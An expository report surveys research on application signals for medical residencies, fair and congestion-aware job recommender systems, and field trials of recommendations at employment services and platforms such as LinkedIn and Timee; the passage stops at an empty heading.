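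Later evidence is also mixed. Valadez, Liang and colleagues, in *A Review of Program Signaling Effects, Perceptions, and Trends for Medical Residencies*, report that among applicants who signalled orthopaedics programmes, women were more likely than men to get interviews. There was no such difference for under-represented applicants, and signals did not change either group's odds of matching.

The differences between types of applicant are much larger. For internal medicine in 2022, Rosenblatt and colleagues found that a signal raised the median chance of an interview from 30 to 60 per cent for MDs and from 2 to 14 per cent for international graduates. MDs gained more percentage points, although the chance for international graduates rose sevenfold. Even with a signal, international graduates' median chance was less than half that of MDs without one.

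Byrd and colleagues found a stronger effect for MDs in emergency medicine and anaesthesiology, but for DOs and international graduates in internal medicine. According to an AAMC summary, MDs benefited most. Some of this disagreement may come from whether researchers measure the gain in percentage points or relative to each group's starting point.

### When unsignalled applications stop counting

When applicants have only a few signals, most programmes get too few signallers to fill their interviews and have to consider other applicants, but they may not need to when applicants have many signals. In the 2023–24 season, about 10 per cent of a typical paediatrics programme's applicants had signalled it, compared with 47 per cent in orthopaedic surgery, where each applicant had 30 signals. The AAMC predicted at the time that programme directors in specialties like orthopaedic surgery would not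 need to look beyond signallers.

Valadez and colleagues report that just over half of orthopaedics programme directors said they interviewed only applicants who had signalled interest in their programme. The University of Maryland School of Medicine's *ERAS 2026 Guide* warns applicants that many programmes may do this. Byrd and colleagues say that a large allotment of signals works like a filter or an application cap.

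Applicants in some specialties have responded by applying to fewer places. Byrd and colleagues report that the average orthopaedics applicant sent 86 applications in 2022, before signals, and 45 in 2025. In otolaryngology, which now has 25 signals, the average fell from 72 in 2021 to 44 in 2026. In internal medicine, which began with five signals and now has 15, the average barely changed, from 69 in 2022 to 70 in 2025.

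There is a good case for such a cap, because it is the same for everyone and saves money and reading time, and in Beyhaghi and Tardos's model an equal limit can lead to more matches. AAMC found no difference by race or gender in how many signals people sent. But an unofficial cap misleads applicants who do not know about it. An MD who sends 45 orthopaedics applications and uses all 30 signals has a 26 per cent chance of an interview at each signalled programme, and so can expect roughly eight interviews from those programmes and almost none from the other 15.

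People who depend on many applications, each with a small chance of success, have the most to lose. At the median rates, an international graduate in family medicine who sends five signals and applies to 40 other programmes can expect 0.6 interviews from the signals and 1.6 from the other applications. If programmes stopped reading unsignalled applications, this graduate would lose almost three-quarters of their expected interviews, unless programmes gave the freed places to signallers like them. An MD with five signals and ten other applications would lose more interviews, about five, but would still have four.

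Family medicine has kept its limit at five signals partly for this reason. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Why Family Medicine is Maintaining Five Program Signals* (2026) argues that a larger number would dilute each signal and act as an interview cap against people who had not signalled. It reports that 59 per cent of family medicine residents matched at a programme they had signalled, while the other 41 per cent did not.

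Small allotments also have a drawback, because signals concentrate at popular programmes. In specialties with few signals, a tenth of the programmes received 24 per cent of them in 2023–24, compared with 18 per cent in specialties with many. Less popular programmes learn little from signals and have to find applicants in other ways. The Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *2026-27 Tiered Program Signals for IM Residency Programs* reports that community-based programmes interviewed 6 per cent of applicants who had not signalled them, compared with 3 per cent at university programmes.

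Gold and silver signals are meant to combine the advantages of giving applicants few signals and giving them many. This partly works in internal medicine, where the median programme interviewed 50 per cent of MDs who sent a silver signal and 11 per cent of those who sent none. In dermatology, the figures were 61 per cent for gold, 14 per cent for silver and zero for no signal, so a silver signal there does little more than get an application read.

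A signal is also less useful to applicants who do not know where to send it. Valadez and colleagues describe applicants in obstetrics and gynaecology who relied on word of mouth and wanted a list of programmes that ignored unsignalled applications. Before the season opens, programmes could publish whether they ignore such applications, along with their interview rates for each type of applicant. International graduates could then see which dermatology programmes had interviewed no international graduates, even those who sent a gold signal, and send their signals elsewhere.

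## How can recommendations be shared fairly between candidates and employers?

Residency applicants choose where to send their signals, but on a job board the ranking largely determines which vacancies get attention. Most recommender systems predict how well each item suits each user and sort by the result. That works well for films because any number of people can watch the same one, but a vacancy usually goes to one person.

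### When everyone gets the same good advice

Suppose 100 candidates are looking for work and 100 employers have one job each. Every candidate reads only the first advert on their list, and every employer reads only one application. Each candidate has a 90 per cent chance of wanting the job at one famous firm and an 89 per cent chance of wanting any of the others. If the platform sorts each list by the candidate's interest, each list is the best one for that candidate considered alone, but all 100 see the famous firm's advert first, about 90 apply and only one gets a reply. If the platform shows each candidate a different job first, about 89 get a reply, provided that employers would accept any of the candidates.

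In *Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets*, Su, Bayoumi and Joachims (2021) use a similar example to prove that the number of matches lost to this kind of congestion can grow in proportion to market size. Some recent designs still do not address this problem. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) ranks vacancies separately for each job seeker and acknowledges that this may send several people to the same vacancy.

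To count matches, Su and colleagues use a position-based model of attention, in which the chance that someone looks at an item depends only on its place in the list. A common choice is *v*(*k*) = 1/*k*, so people always look at the first item, look at the second half the time and look at the third a third of the time. Candidates read their lists and apply, and then employers read their applicants in order of suitability and reply. The chance that a candidate and an employer match is

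*f* · *v*(*a*) · *g* · *v*(*b*).

Here *f* is the chance that the candidate wants the job, and *a* is the job's rank in the candidate's list. Similarly, *g* is the chance that the employer wants the candidate, and *b* is the candidate's rank among the applicants. If *f* is 0.6 and the job is second on the list, the candidate applies with probability 0.3. If *g* is 0.5 and nobody ranked higher applies, the chance of a match is 0.15. If three higher-ranked candidates apply, it falls to 0.0375. Adding up the chances of a match for every candidate-job pair gives the expected number of matches.

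The last factor depends on what the board shows everyone else, so sorting each list separately does not reliably give the most matches. Many systems for two-sided markets sort by *f* · *g*, which at least accounts for the employer's interest. In simulations by Su and colleagues, this did as well as optimising all the lists together when people's tastes were random, but no better than sorting by the candidate's interest alone when most candidates wanted the same employers. Optimising the lists together almost doubled the number of matches when readers rarely looked beyond the first few items.

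They also tried the rankings on data from a system that suggested contacts to 925 people at a computer science conference. Sorting by the user's own interest gave 604 predicted matches, sorting by *f* · *g* gave 764, and the joint method gave 824. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) provides evidence closer to hiring, from a simulation of Timee, a platform for short-term work. Under a greedy recommender, 57.6 per cent of the workers searching in each round found a job, compared with about 70 per cent under the best methods of controlling exposure. The ratio of workers to jobs was arbitrary, so the improvement is more informative than the levels.

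A job is worth less to a candidate when ninety other people apply for it, so a candidate may be better off even if the board hides the job they would like most. In Su and colleagues' simulated market, nobody lost matches when the board switched everyone from lists sorted by their own interest to jointly optimised ones. In the conference data, more than 88 per cent of people gained, but the rest did not.

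### Sharing the top position

A job board can increase total matches and still share them unfairly. Suppose an employer's list has two candidates, who would match with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 if the employer looked at them. The employer always looks at the first position but looks at the second position only half the time.

| Order | First candidate's chance | Second candidate's chance | Expected matches |
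|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.50 | 0.245 | 0.745 |
| Alternating | 0.375 | 0.3675 | 0.7425 |

The fixed order produces one extra match for every 400 such lists, but it gives the second candidate, who is almost as good as the first, less than half the first candidate's chance.

*Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) uses an example like this to show that maximising matches can create envy. In its model, a candidate envies another if they would expect more matches with the other's positions in employers' lists. The second candidate would have a 0.49 chance of a match in the first one's place, so they envy the first when the order is fixed but not when it alternates. Recommendations are doubly envy-free if no candidate envies another candidate and no employer envies another employer.

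Random lists always pass this test because they give everyone the same exposure, but they waste attention. If only one of two candidates wants a job, a random list still puts the other one first half the time.

Candidates can receive unequal exposure without envying each other. Suppose candidate *a* would match with probability 0.6 at employer X and 0.3 at employer Y, candidate *b* has the opposite chances, and being ranked second halves a candidate's chance of a match. If X always ranks *a* first and Y always ranks *b* first, each candidate expects 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 matches. Each would expect only 0.6 with the other's positions, so neither envies the other. No other arrangement gives more matches in total.

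### Multiplying instead of adding

To find arrangements like this, Tomita and Yokoyama use Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's expected matches instead of adding them. In the example with one employer, let *x* be the share of the time that the first candidate has the top position. The two chances are 0.50(1 + *x*)/2 and 0.49(2 − *x*)/2. Their sum keeps rising as *x* rises, so maximising matches means setting *x* to 1. Their product is

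0.245 · (1 + *x*)(2 − *x*)/4,

which is largest when *x* is one half.

The match probabilities affect only the constant at the front, so the answer would be the same if the second candidate's probability were 0.05. Alternating would then cut the expected matches by 21 per cent, from 0.525 to 0.4125. The reduction is close to zero when the candidates have similar match probabilities and becomes large as those probabilities move further apart.

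Maximising the product of candidates' expected matches prevents envy when employers look only at the top position. Suppose the board takes a little of *k*'s time at the top of some employer's list and gives it to *i*. If the product is already as large as possible, this cannot increase it, so *k*'s expected matches must fall by at least as large a percentage as *i*'s rise. The same holds for each bit of *k*'s time at the top of any list. All of that time together provides 100 per cent of *k*'s expected matches, so it would give *i* at most 100 per cent of what *i* already has, and *i* would not gain by swapping.

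This argument is no longer exact when people look further down a list, because nobody can occupy two positions in the list at once. Tomita and Yokoyama prove that any remaining envy is small if everyone has enough others on their own side of the market with similar match probabilities.

Because both sides receive lists, there are two products to maximise. The method works on them in turn:

1. Start with some set of lists for candidates and employers.
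2. Keep the employers' lists fixed and adjust the candidates' lists to raise the product of the employers' expected matches.
3. Keep the candidates' lists fixed and adjust the employers' lists to raise the product of the candidates' expected matches.
4. Repeat until the lists hardly change.

Each step is a standard optimisation problem, but the whole process is not guaranteed to find the best combination of lists. It did converge in the experiments.

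### What it costs to remove envy

In one simulation, Tomita and Yokoyama put 75 people on one side and 50 on the other. They varied how much people's preferences followed a common order of popularity rather than being purely individual. The table shows the number of cases, out of a possible 8,000, in which one person envies another on the same side.

| Weight of common popularity | Matches, sorting by own preference | Matches, maximising the total | Matches, Nash method | Envious pairs, maximising the total | Envious pairs, Nash method |
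|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.9 | 136.4 | 136.0 | 21 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 72.9 | 107.9 | 105.6 | 84 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 75.3 | 90.5 | 79.6 | 2,465 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 79.6 | 79.5 | 71.3 | 3,877 | 2.5 |

When tastes differ, the Nash method removes nearly all the envy and reduces matches by less than 1 per cent, but the loss rises to 10 to 12 per cent when nearly everyone wants the same people. In the last row, it produces fewer matches than sorting by each person's own preference. Job markets probably fall between these two cases, because candidates agree about famous employers but differ about location and type of work.

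A platform can also compromise between maximising the total number of matches and using the Nash method. It does this by maximising the sum of everyone's expected matches, each raised to a power *α* between 0 and 1. At *α* = 1 this maximises the number of matches, and as *α* approaches 0 it becomes the Nash method. Tomita and Yokoyama ran a fast approximate version on preferences estimated from speed-dating events with about 550 participants.

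| Setting | Expected matches | Envious pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *α* = 1 | 160 | 8,460 |
| *α* = 0.6 | 157 | 3,913 |
| *α* = 0.2 | 149 | 376 |
| Nash method | 132 | 35 |

Removing most of the envy reduces the number of matches by 7 per cent, and removing almost all of the rest reduces it by a further 11 per cent. However, the approximation does not maximise matches very well. A simpler method, which fills one position in everyone's list at a time by finding the best overall matching, produced 180 matches with 1,754 envious pairs.

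The other real dataset came from 200 men and 200 women on a Japanese dating platform. The Nash method reduced envious pairs from 765 to 45, but also reduced expected matches from 111 to 90. Sorting by each person's own preference produced 60 matches.

None of these data come from hiring, and the model suits dating better than hiring. In the model, two people match only if each finds the other in their own list, whereas an employer receives a job application directly. The model also counts a person's fifth match as much as the first, although a candidate may need only one job offer. The count of envious pairs treats a tiny disadvantage the same as a huge one.

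### Spreading applicants over vacancies

Several other methods directly target congestion, and researchers have tested some on job data. One uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to destinations at the lowest cost. Suppose one candidate fits job A at 0.9 and job B at 0.8, while another fits them at 0.9 and 0.3. Sorting by fit sends both to A. If each job must receive the same amount of attention, the plan with the highest total fit sends the second candidate to A and the first to B, because the first loses less fit by moving.

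In general, the plan sets how much of candidate *u*'s attention, *F*(*u*, *i*), goes to vacancy *i*. It minimises the sum of *F*(*u*, *i*) · *d*(*u*, *i*), where *d* is low when the predicted fit is good. Every candidate has the same amount of attention to give, and every vacancy receives the same total.

In *ReCon*, Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues (2023) train a recommender to spread its recommendations more evenly across vacancies. The model minimises its usual prediction error plus *λ* times a transport cost, and a larger *λ* makes the spread more even. They tested it on ten days of applications from VDAB, the employment service of Flanders, and from the job site CareerBuilder. With some settings, it spread vacancies more evenly than the original recommender and predicted people's applications about as well or better. The records contain applications but not hires, so they cannot show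 whether the change would have filled more jobs. The method also gives every vacancy the same attention, whether the employer has fifty places or one, although the equations would allow different amounts.

Another approach is to cap the number of recommendations for each applicant and for each job. *Improving the Diversity and Fairness in Job Recommendations* (Unecha, Moh and Moh, 2025) does this with deferred acceptance. It reports that, on real application data, this method spread recommendations more evenly than ReCon with comparable accuracy. Stability matters less here than in a clearinghouse, because a recommendation does not commit anyone to a job. Deferred acceptance is useful mainly because it respects both caps and takes both sides' preferences into account.

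A cap on the number of recommendations can still leave employers with very different workloads. If a job board shows two vacancies to ten people each, and 80 per cent apply to the first but only 10 per cent to the second, the first employer can expect eight applications and the second employer one. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) instead caps the expected number of responses, using a method designed for and tried on a dating platform. With a cap of two expected applications, the job board could show the first vacancy to two or three people and the second to twenty.

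They also count matches in a way that allows for congestion. If someone expects *μ* matches but can pursue only one, the expected number of useful matches is 1 − exp(−*μ*). In a job market, four expected matches would count as 0.98 of a hire if they were all with one employer with a single vacancy, but as 2.53 hires if they were spread evenly over four such employers.

### Combining two predictions

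Rus, Mansoury and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Candidate and Recruiter Preferences for Fair Two-Sided Job Matching*, combine a prediction of the candidate's interest with a prediction of the recruiter's. The score for a job is

*α* · (candidate's interest) + (1 − *α*) · (recruiter's interest),

where *α* now sets the balance between the two sides. At *α* = 0.5, a job with interest scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.5, while a job with 0.6 on both sides gets 0.6 and moves ahead of it. One version chooses a separate *α* for each candidate to make the resulting list as fair as possible to groups of jobs.

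They tested this method on 10,000 users of XING, a German career network. When it aimed at fair exposure for jobs inside and outside Germany, the gap between the two groups across all lists fell from 0.89 to 0.57 on their measure. Candidates and jobs agreed on an average of 24 per cent of three features (industry, discipline and seniority), up from 20 per cent. But a standard score for how well the lists predicted candidates' own choices fell from 0.16 to 0.10. Some of that loss is deliberate, since the method ranks lower the jobs that only the candidate wants. Candidates may still notice that the recommendations are less appealing.

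The recruiter's side of this experiment is weak. The full dataset has about 340,000 interactions by candidates but only about 2,500 by recruiters, too few to train a model. Rus and colleagues therefore reversed the candidates' data, treating a candidate's click on a job as a sign of the recruiter's interest in the candidate. This substitute overlapped with the real recruiter data by 55 per cent. The results show that combining two rankings can spread exposure, but they are much weaker evidence of whether recruiters would have wanted the candidates. Fusion also scores jobs for each candidate separately, so nothing in the formula prevents it from sending everyone to the same vacancy.

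### When everyone has several interviews

A platform can use chance to share recommendations, but an interview either happens or does not. If one candidate is better than all the others and only some employers can interview them, the employers who can't will envy those who can. Research on fair division, the study of how to divide goods between people who value them differently, handles this with a weaker standard called envy-freeness up to one item. An allocation meets it if any envy one person has for another's share would end once a single item was removed from that share.

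In *Two-Sided Matching Meets Fair Division*, Freeman, Micha and Shah apply envy-freeness up to one match to both sides and call it double envy-freeness up to one match. Suppose five candidates and five employers can each have two interviews. All candidates rank the employers A to E, and all employers rank the candidates 1 to 5. Over two rounds, the candidates take turns choosing the best employer that still has a free interview.

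| | Candidates choose in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Candidates choose in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A interviews | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| B interviews | 3 and 4 | 2 and 5 |
| C interviews | 1 and 5 | 1 and 4 |
| D interviews | 2 and 3 | 3 and 5 |
| E interviews | 4 and 5 | 2 and 4 |

Taking turns is fair to the candidates in either order. In the first order, B might still envy A after we remove candidate 1, because candidate 2 alone could be worth more to B than candidates 3 and 4 together. In the second order, removing one candidate is always enough to end the envy.

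Freeman and colleagues prove that a suitable order always exists, and is easy to compute, when all candidates rank employers the same way, all employers rank candidates the same way, and the two sides have the same total number of interviews. Their guarantee is slightly stronger than the basic definition because it holds for any values consistent with the rankings.

This stronger guarantee can fail when people disagree about rankings. It still holds if only one side has a common ranking, provided that the two sides are equal in number and everyone has two interviews. But if 36 employers have three interviews each and 54 candidates have two, some markets have no complete schedule that satisfies it, even though all the employers rank the candidates identically. The basic version might still be possible in such a market, depending on how much people value each interview.

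The test also cannot show whether final jobs are assigned fairly to candidates. When each candidate gets one job, no one can envy another by more than one match, so every assignment passes.

### Fairness between employers

Employers that hire several people can still compare their teams. Igarashi, Kamiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Sided Fairness in Many-to-One Matching*, describe how this comparison can conflict with the rule against justified envy among candidates. Four candidates all prefer employer X to employer Y, and the employers value them as follows.

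| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Value to Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If neither employer is to envy the other by more than one person, Y must get candidate 1 or 2, and X must then get candidate 3 or 4. So X employs someone it values at 2 while someone it values at 3 works at Y, and the person at Y has justified envy. Every assignment that meets both envy limits has this problem. The conflict can still arise if employers are allowed to envy by two people, or by any other fixed number.

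Igarashi and colleagues resolve it by ignoring some of the employers' envy. When Y compares itself with X, it leaves out any candidate at X who prefers X to Y. Y then has no complaint in the example, even if X gets candidates 1 and 2. Their algorithm always meets this weaker test and leaves no candidate with justified envy. It also keeps the number of candidates per employer within one of each other, and no group of candidates can all gain by misreporting their preferences.

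The algorithm helps unpopular employers only when candidates are indifferent between employers. If no candidate minds where they work, it lets employers take turns choosing, like teams in a sports draft. If every candidate has strict preferences, it gives the same result as deferred acceptance, so a hospital that every doctor ranks last gets the doctors no other hospital took. That seems right if candidates' wishes should come first, but it will not satisfy an organiser who wants to staff every hospital well.

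An organiser could insist on the stricter test and accept some instability. Qin (2026), in *Fairness-Stability Trade-offs in Many-to-One Matching*, calculates how much instability this would involve in a market where wages can adjust. Suppose two workers are each worth 10 to one firm and 8 to another. Output is highest, at 20, when both work at the first firm, but the second firm would then envy the first even if one of the workers were left out of the comparison. Placing one worker at each firm reduces output to 18. The first firm and the two workers could produce 20 by themselves, so whatever the wages, their combined share is at most 90 per cent of what they could produce together.

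Let *δ* be the lowest ratio, across all workers, of a worker's value at a firm that can use them to their value at their best firm. Here *δ* is 0.8. Qin proves that, with two firms, there is always a fair assignment that gives every group at least (1 + *δ*)/2 of what it could produce alone, and that no higher guarantee is possible. As the number of firms grows, the guarantee falls towards *δ*. Sharing workers evenly therefore causes little instability when they would be nearly as productive at other firms, but a great deal when they are specialists. Qin also points out that fairness between firms is no substitute for fairness to workers.

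### Envy and prejudice

*Fairness and Efficiency in Two-Sided Matching Markets* (Jain, Jha and Solanki, 2025) uses different standards for the two sides when assigning teaching assistants to university courses, because a standard based only on envy can be met when everyone does equally badly. Each course must get assistants whose average value to it reaches a minimum, and no assistant may lose a preferred course to someone with the same or a lower grade in it. Finding such an assignment is NP-hard even with two courses, though some restricted cases are easy.

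The more serious omission is that envy-freeness does not account for protected groups. It takes the match probabilities as given, just as the test for justified envy takes employers' rankings as given. Suppose two equally able candidates share the top position at one employer, but prejudice has cut one candidate's match probability from 0.50 to 0.25. Their chances of a match are then 0.375 and 0.1875. The second candidate does not envy the first, because they have the same exposure and swapping positions would gain nothing. If the same happened to everyone in the second candidate's group, that group's impact ratio would be 0.5.

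In this example, the Nash method does not make the prejudice worse. Maximising matches would give the first candidate the top position every time and reduce the second candidate's chance to 0.125. The Nash method still alternates the two candidates in the top position, because halving one person's probability halves the product whatever the order. For the same reason, it does not compensate for the prejudice.

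A job board could add a rule about fairness between groups, or give that goal a vote, as SCRUF-D does. Su and colleagues suggest that their method could include limits on each group's exposure, but leave this to future work. Rus and colleagues compare groups, but only by country and by whether someone has paid for a premium account, because the XING data contain nothing closer to a protected trait. In the United States, a board that moved candidates up or down employers' lists because of their race or sex could face a claim of disparate treatment. It would be safer to start by comparing each group's expected matches as well as its exposure, and checking whether the predictions behind them understate anyone's chances.

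## What happened when platforms changed who is shown to whom?

When a platform uses a model to predict each group's matches, it has to guess where people will apply and whom employers will choose. Employment services, job sites and advertisers have therefore tried new rankings on real users. Public employment services provide the best evidence because they can often link what job seekers saw to official records of who found work.

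### Jobs people like and jobs they can get

The French public employment service can rank vacancies by a score for how well they fit the criteria a job seeker has given. Occupation and skills make up two-thirds of the score, and most of the rest is distance, pay, hours and qualifications. The service can also train a model on past hires and rank vacancies by the job seeker's chance of getting them. The two rankings have little in common. On average, the model's top vacancy ranked 2,027th on the criteria list, and the vacancy that best fitted the criteria ranked 4,403rd on the model's list.

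*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* argues that neither ranking is right by itself. A vacancy's value to a job seeker is roughly the chance of getting the job times the gain from having it, minus the effort of applying. Suppose three vacancies take about the same effort to apply for.

| Vacancy | Gain from the job | Chance of getting it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2% | 0.20 |
| B | 5 | 6% | 0.30 |
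| C | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |

B is worth the most, but ranking by taste puts A first and ranking by chance puts C first. Past applications are also an imperfect guide, because they show that a job seemed worth applying for but not how much the applicant stood to gain.

The researchers tested several rankings by emailing job seekers in one French region a list of ten vacancies. In March 2022, 18,947 people opened their list. They clicked on 4.2 per cent of vacancies chosen by the criteria, and on about 4.8 per cent when the researchers took the half of a pool of vacancies with the best hiring prospects and sorted it by the criteria. In a June 2023 test with 30,973 people, two new models that also learned from past applications drew about twice as many applications as the criteria did.

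Even then, people applied to fewer than 1 per cent of the vacancies they saw. The first trial led to only three recorded hires. In the second, one mixed ranking led to about three times as many hires as ranking by the criteria, but this is weak evidence because there were so few hires. Everyone in the trials received a list, so the results compare rankings and do not show whether recommendations help people find work.

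The study leaves fairness to future work, although the model trained on hires uses age, sex and children as inputs. If employers have seldom hired women for some jobs, the model may learn to show women those jobs less often. That might spare a woman a wasted application to a prejudiced employer. But it would also keep her out of that employer's records, where a high rejection rate for women could be evidence of discrimination.

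### Planning for congestion

A larger French experiment tried to avoid sending everyone to the same employers. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, used a public website that lists firms likely to hire, whether or not they have advertised a vacancy. In late 2019 they emailed 533,557 job seekers links to particular firms and compared them with 266,740 who received no email.

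The researchers chose the links with a model that maximised expected employment in each local area. It recommended firms more often if they were likely to hire, and less often if the job was far from the job seeker's usual occupation. In the model, each extra application to a firm produced fewer hires than the one before. A lottery weighted by these calculations then determined which firms each person saw, so that the researchers could compare recommended pairs of job seeker and firm with similar pairs that were not recommended.

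Over the next four months, the emails raised the share of people who found short-term work by 0.14 percentage points, from about 15.4 per cent. If the emails had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9 per cent of the time. The share who found any kind of job did not change significantly. A job seeker was 18 per cent more likely to get a job at a firm if the email recommended it, but such hires were still very rare.

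The main problem was that few people changed where they applied. In a survey, job seekers said they had applied to about 7 per cent of the recommended firms, and the researchers estimate that they would have applied to about 6 per cent anyway. The recommended firms were well chosen. About one application in 143 to these firms led to a job, whereas one in 386 would have done so if people had applied across all the firms on the website.

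Behaghel and colleagues also varied how often they recommended each firm. They emailed recommendations for each firm to an average of about 41 people in one group and about 85 in the other. Applications succeeded 0.77 per cent of the time in the first group and 0.66 per cent in the second, a difference of 13 per cent. But they estimated that the extra recommendations increased applications by only about 4 per cent. Even if firms had made no extra hires, that would lower the success rate by only about 4 per cent, so much of the gap may be due to chance.

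### How an ordinary trial misses displacement

Displacement happens when one person gets a job that someone else would otherwise have had. Suppose 100 people are competing for 30 jobs, and researchers running a randomised trial give half of them advice. Without the advice, 15 people in each half would find work, but with it, 18 of the advised and 12 of the others do. The total is still 30, although the success rates of 36 and 24 per cent make the benefit look large.

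A trial can also make advice look less useful than it is. If people who receive the same advice all apply for the same few jobs, they mostly take jobs from each other. They then do no better than people who received no advice, although each would have gained if fewer others had received the advice.

To measure displacement, researchers can randomly vary the share of people who get advice in each place, then randomly choose who gets it there. Comparing unadvised people in places where many others got advice with those in places where few did shows whether advice harms people who do not get it. The same comparison among advised people shows whether advice helps them less when more people get it.

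Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, tested online job search advice on 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark. Ten municipalities gave nobody advice, 44 gave it to about 60 per cent of job seekers and 44 to about 90 per cent. The advice appeared on a website that benefit recipients had to visit every week. Some saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, some saw suggestions for related occupations, and some saw both.

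The table uses their estimates for people who saw only the suggestions. It gives earnings over the following year, in Danish kroner, relative to those of unadvised people in areas where fewer than half of job seekers got advice. Average earnings were about 146,000 kroner.

| Share advised in the area | Advised | Unadvised | Gap within the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +12,700 | 0 | 12,700 |
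| 50% to 75% | +4,500 | +3,300 | 1,200 |
| Above 75% | +1,000 | +3,000 | −2,000 |

The suggestions raised earnings by nearly 9 per cent in areas where few people got them, but the gain disappeared where most people got advice. An ordinary comparison across the whole country found no clear effect on the year's earnings, because it combined these areas.

People who received no advice did not lose out, and may have gained a little because advised people moved to other occupations. Application data support this explanation. As the share of advised people rose, advised people tended to apply in occupations with more applicants per vacancy, while those without advice faced less competition.

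The largest gain depends on a small part of the country. Altmann and colleagues defined each area as a municipality and its neighbours, so the share of advised people could fall below half only near the ten municipalities that gave no advice. But earnings among the previous year's job seekers did not differ significantly between the areas, which makes it less likely that these places were simply better for finding work.

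Behaghel and colleagues also left some French areas out of their experiment to measure displacement, but the emails had too small an effect for the comparison to be useful. An earlier version of the study, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search* (2022), reported that recommending nearby occupations to job seekers significantly reduced congestion in their original ones. The 2024 version describes its estimates of such indirect effects as very imprecise, so the earlier finding deserves little weight.

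### Who should get the advice?

If advice works only when a minority of job seekers get it, an employment service has to choose who gets it. In the Danish trial, occupational suggestions mainly helped people whose usual occupations had few vacancies. Where few people got advice, the effect on this group's working hours was about four times as large as the effect for other job seekers. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026) found in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* that suggestions helped long-term unemployed people find stable jobs and earn more, especially those who had been out of work longest. Giving these people priority would help some of the job seekers with the worst prospects and limit congestion.

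Some people are also less likely to act on advice. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), occupational recommendations increased applications by 11 per cent among job seekers who were accurate or optimistic about their prospects, while pessimistic job seekers largely ignored them. An employment service that gives everyone the same suggestions may therefore mostly change how already confident people search.

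Congestion can also harm people with few alternatives the most. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated recommending every suitable programme to every eligible student in New York City's high-school match, which raises the same problem as a job match. Acceptance rates fell sharply, and students with the fewest good programmes nearby were the least likely to get into the ones recommended to them.

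In the real match, the researchers capped how many students were recommended each programme. Of the 444 students who received recommendations, 16.4 per cent listed a recommended programme. Of the 822 in the control group, 10.5 per cent listed one that the system would have recommended to them. No student who received recommendations was rejected by a recommended programme, but only 25 of them could have been, because the rest either did not apply to one or got a place they preferred.

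### Switching a whole region

A platform can also change the ranking for a whole region, to avoid comparing people who compete with each other. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* reports such a trial on Timee, a Japanese platform for short-term work. For a month in early 2026, workers in Aomori prefecture got a new recommender, while those in neighbouring Iwate kept the old one. The new system gave more exposure to employers that had posted many shifts and struggled to fill them.

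Matches increased in Aomori relative to Iwate, and fewer jobs went almost unseen. Workers were also more likely to save a job they saw, apparently because the new system repeated jobs less often. The share of posted shifts that employers filled did not detectably change.

This design has only one region on each side, so heavy snow in one prefecture or a large employer's hiring drive could be mistaken for an effect of the recommender. Switching several pairs of regions would make the results much more convincing. The main fairness result also concerns only employers. It shows that exposure was spread more evenly across their jobs, but not which workers got the extra matches.

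### LinkedIn's representative ranking

LinkedIn changed the lists that recruiters see. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a method that makes the top of a list resemble the pool of candidates who meet the recruiter's search criteria. If a group makes up a share *p* of that pool, the first *k* places must include *pk* of its members, rounded either down or up.

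The simplest version fills the list from the top:

1. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, take the best remaining candidate from that group. If several groups are, take the best candidate among them.
2. Otherwise, take the best remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

Suppose men are 60 per cent of the qualified pool and women 40 per cent. The top men score 95, 93, 91 and 90, and the top women score 89 and 85.

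| Place | By score | Representative ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 95 | Man, 95 | Highest score |
| 2 | Man, 93 | Man, 93 | Highest remaining score |
| 3 | Man, 91 | Woman, 89 | The first three must include a woman |
| 4 | Man, 90 | Man, 91 | Highest remaining score |
| 5 | Woman, 89 | Woman, 85 | The first five must include two women |

The man who scored 90 drops from fourth to sixth place. If recruiters read only five names, he loses his chance to a woman who scored 85. As with a reserve, how fair that is to him depends partly on how accurate the scores are.

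The simple version always works with up to three groups but can fail with four or more, so the researchers also give a version that avoids this. LinkedIn tested representative ranking by gender with recruiters on its platform. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, and business measures, such as the messages recruiters sent and candidates accepted, did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the ranking for all users of its recruiting product.

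This is good evidence that a large platform can change its lists without driving recruiters away, but the test did not measure hiring, so it does not show whether more women got jobs. The method also leaves the recruiter's search criteria unchanged. If a recruiter requires ten years of unbroken experience and this excludes many women, a list that perfectly represents the remaining candidates will still contain few women.

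Wall and Schellmann (2021), in *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased*, report one reason the original lists needed correcting. LinkedIn's algorithms had considered how likely people were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter, which favoured men because they tended to seek new jobs more aggressively. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), the company's researchers put more emphasis on whether a given score predicts the same result for every group. That check can detect scores that underrate women, but it does not require a representative list.

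### Do employers choose differently?

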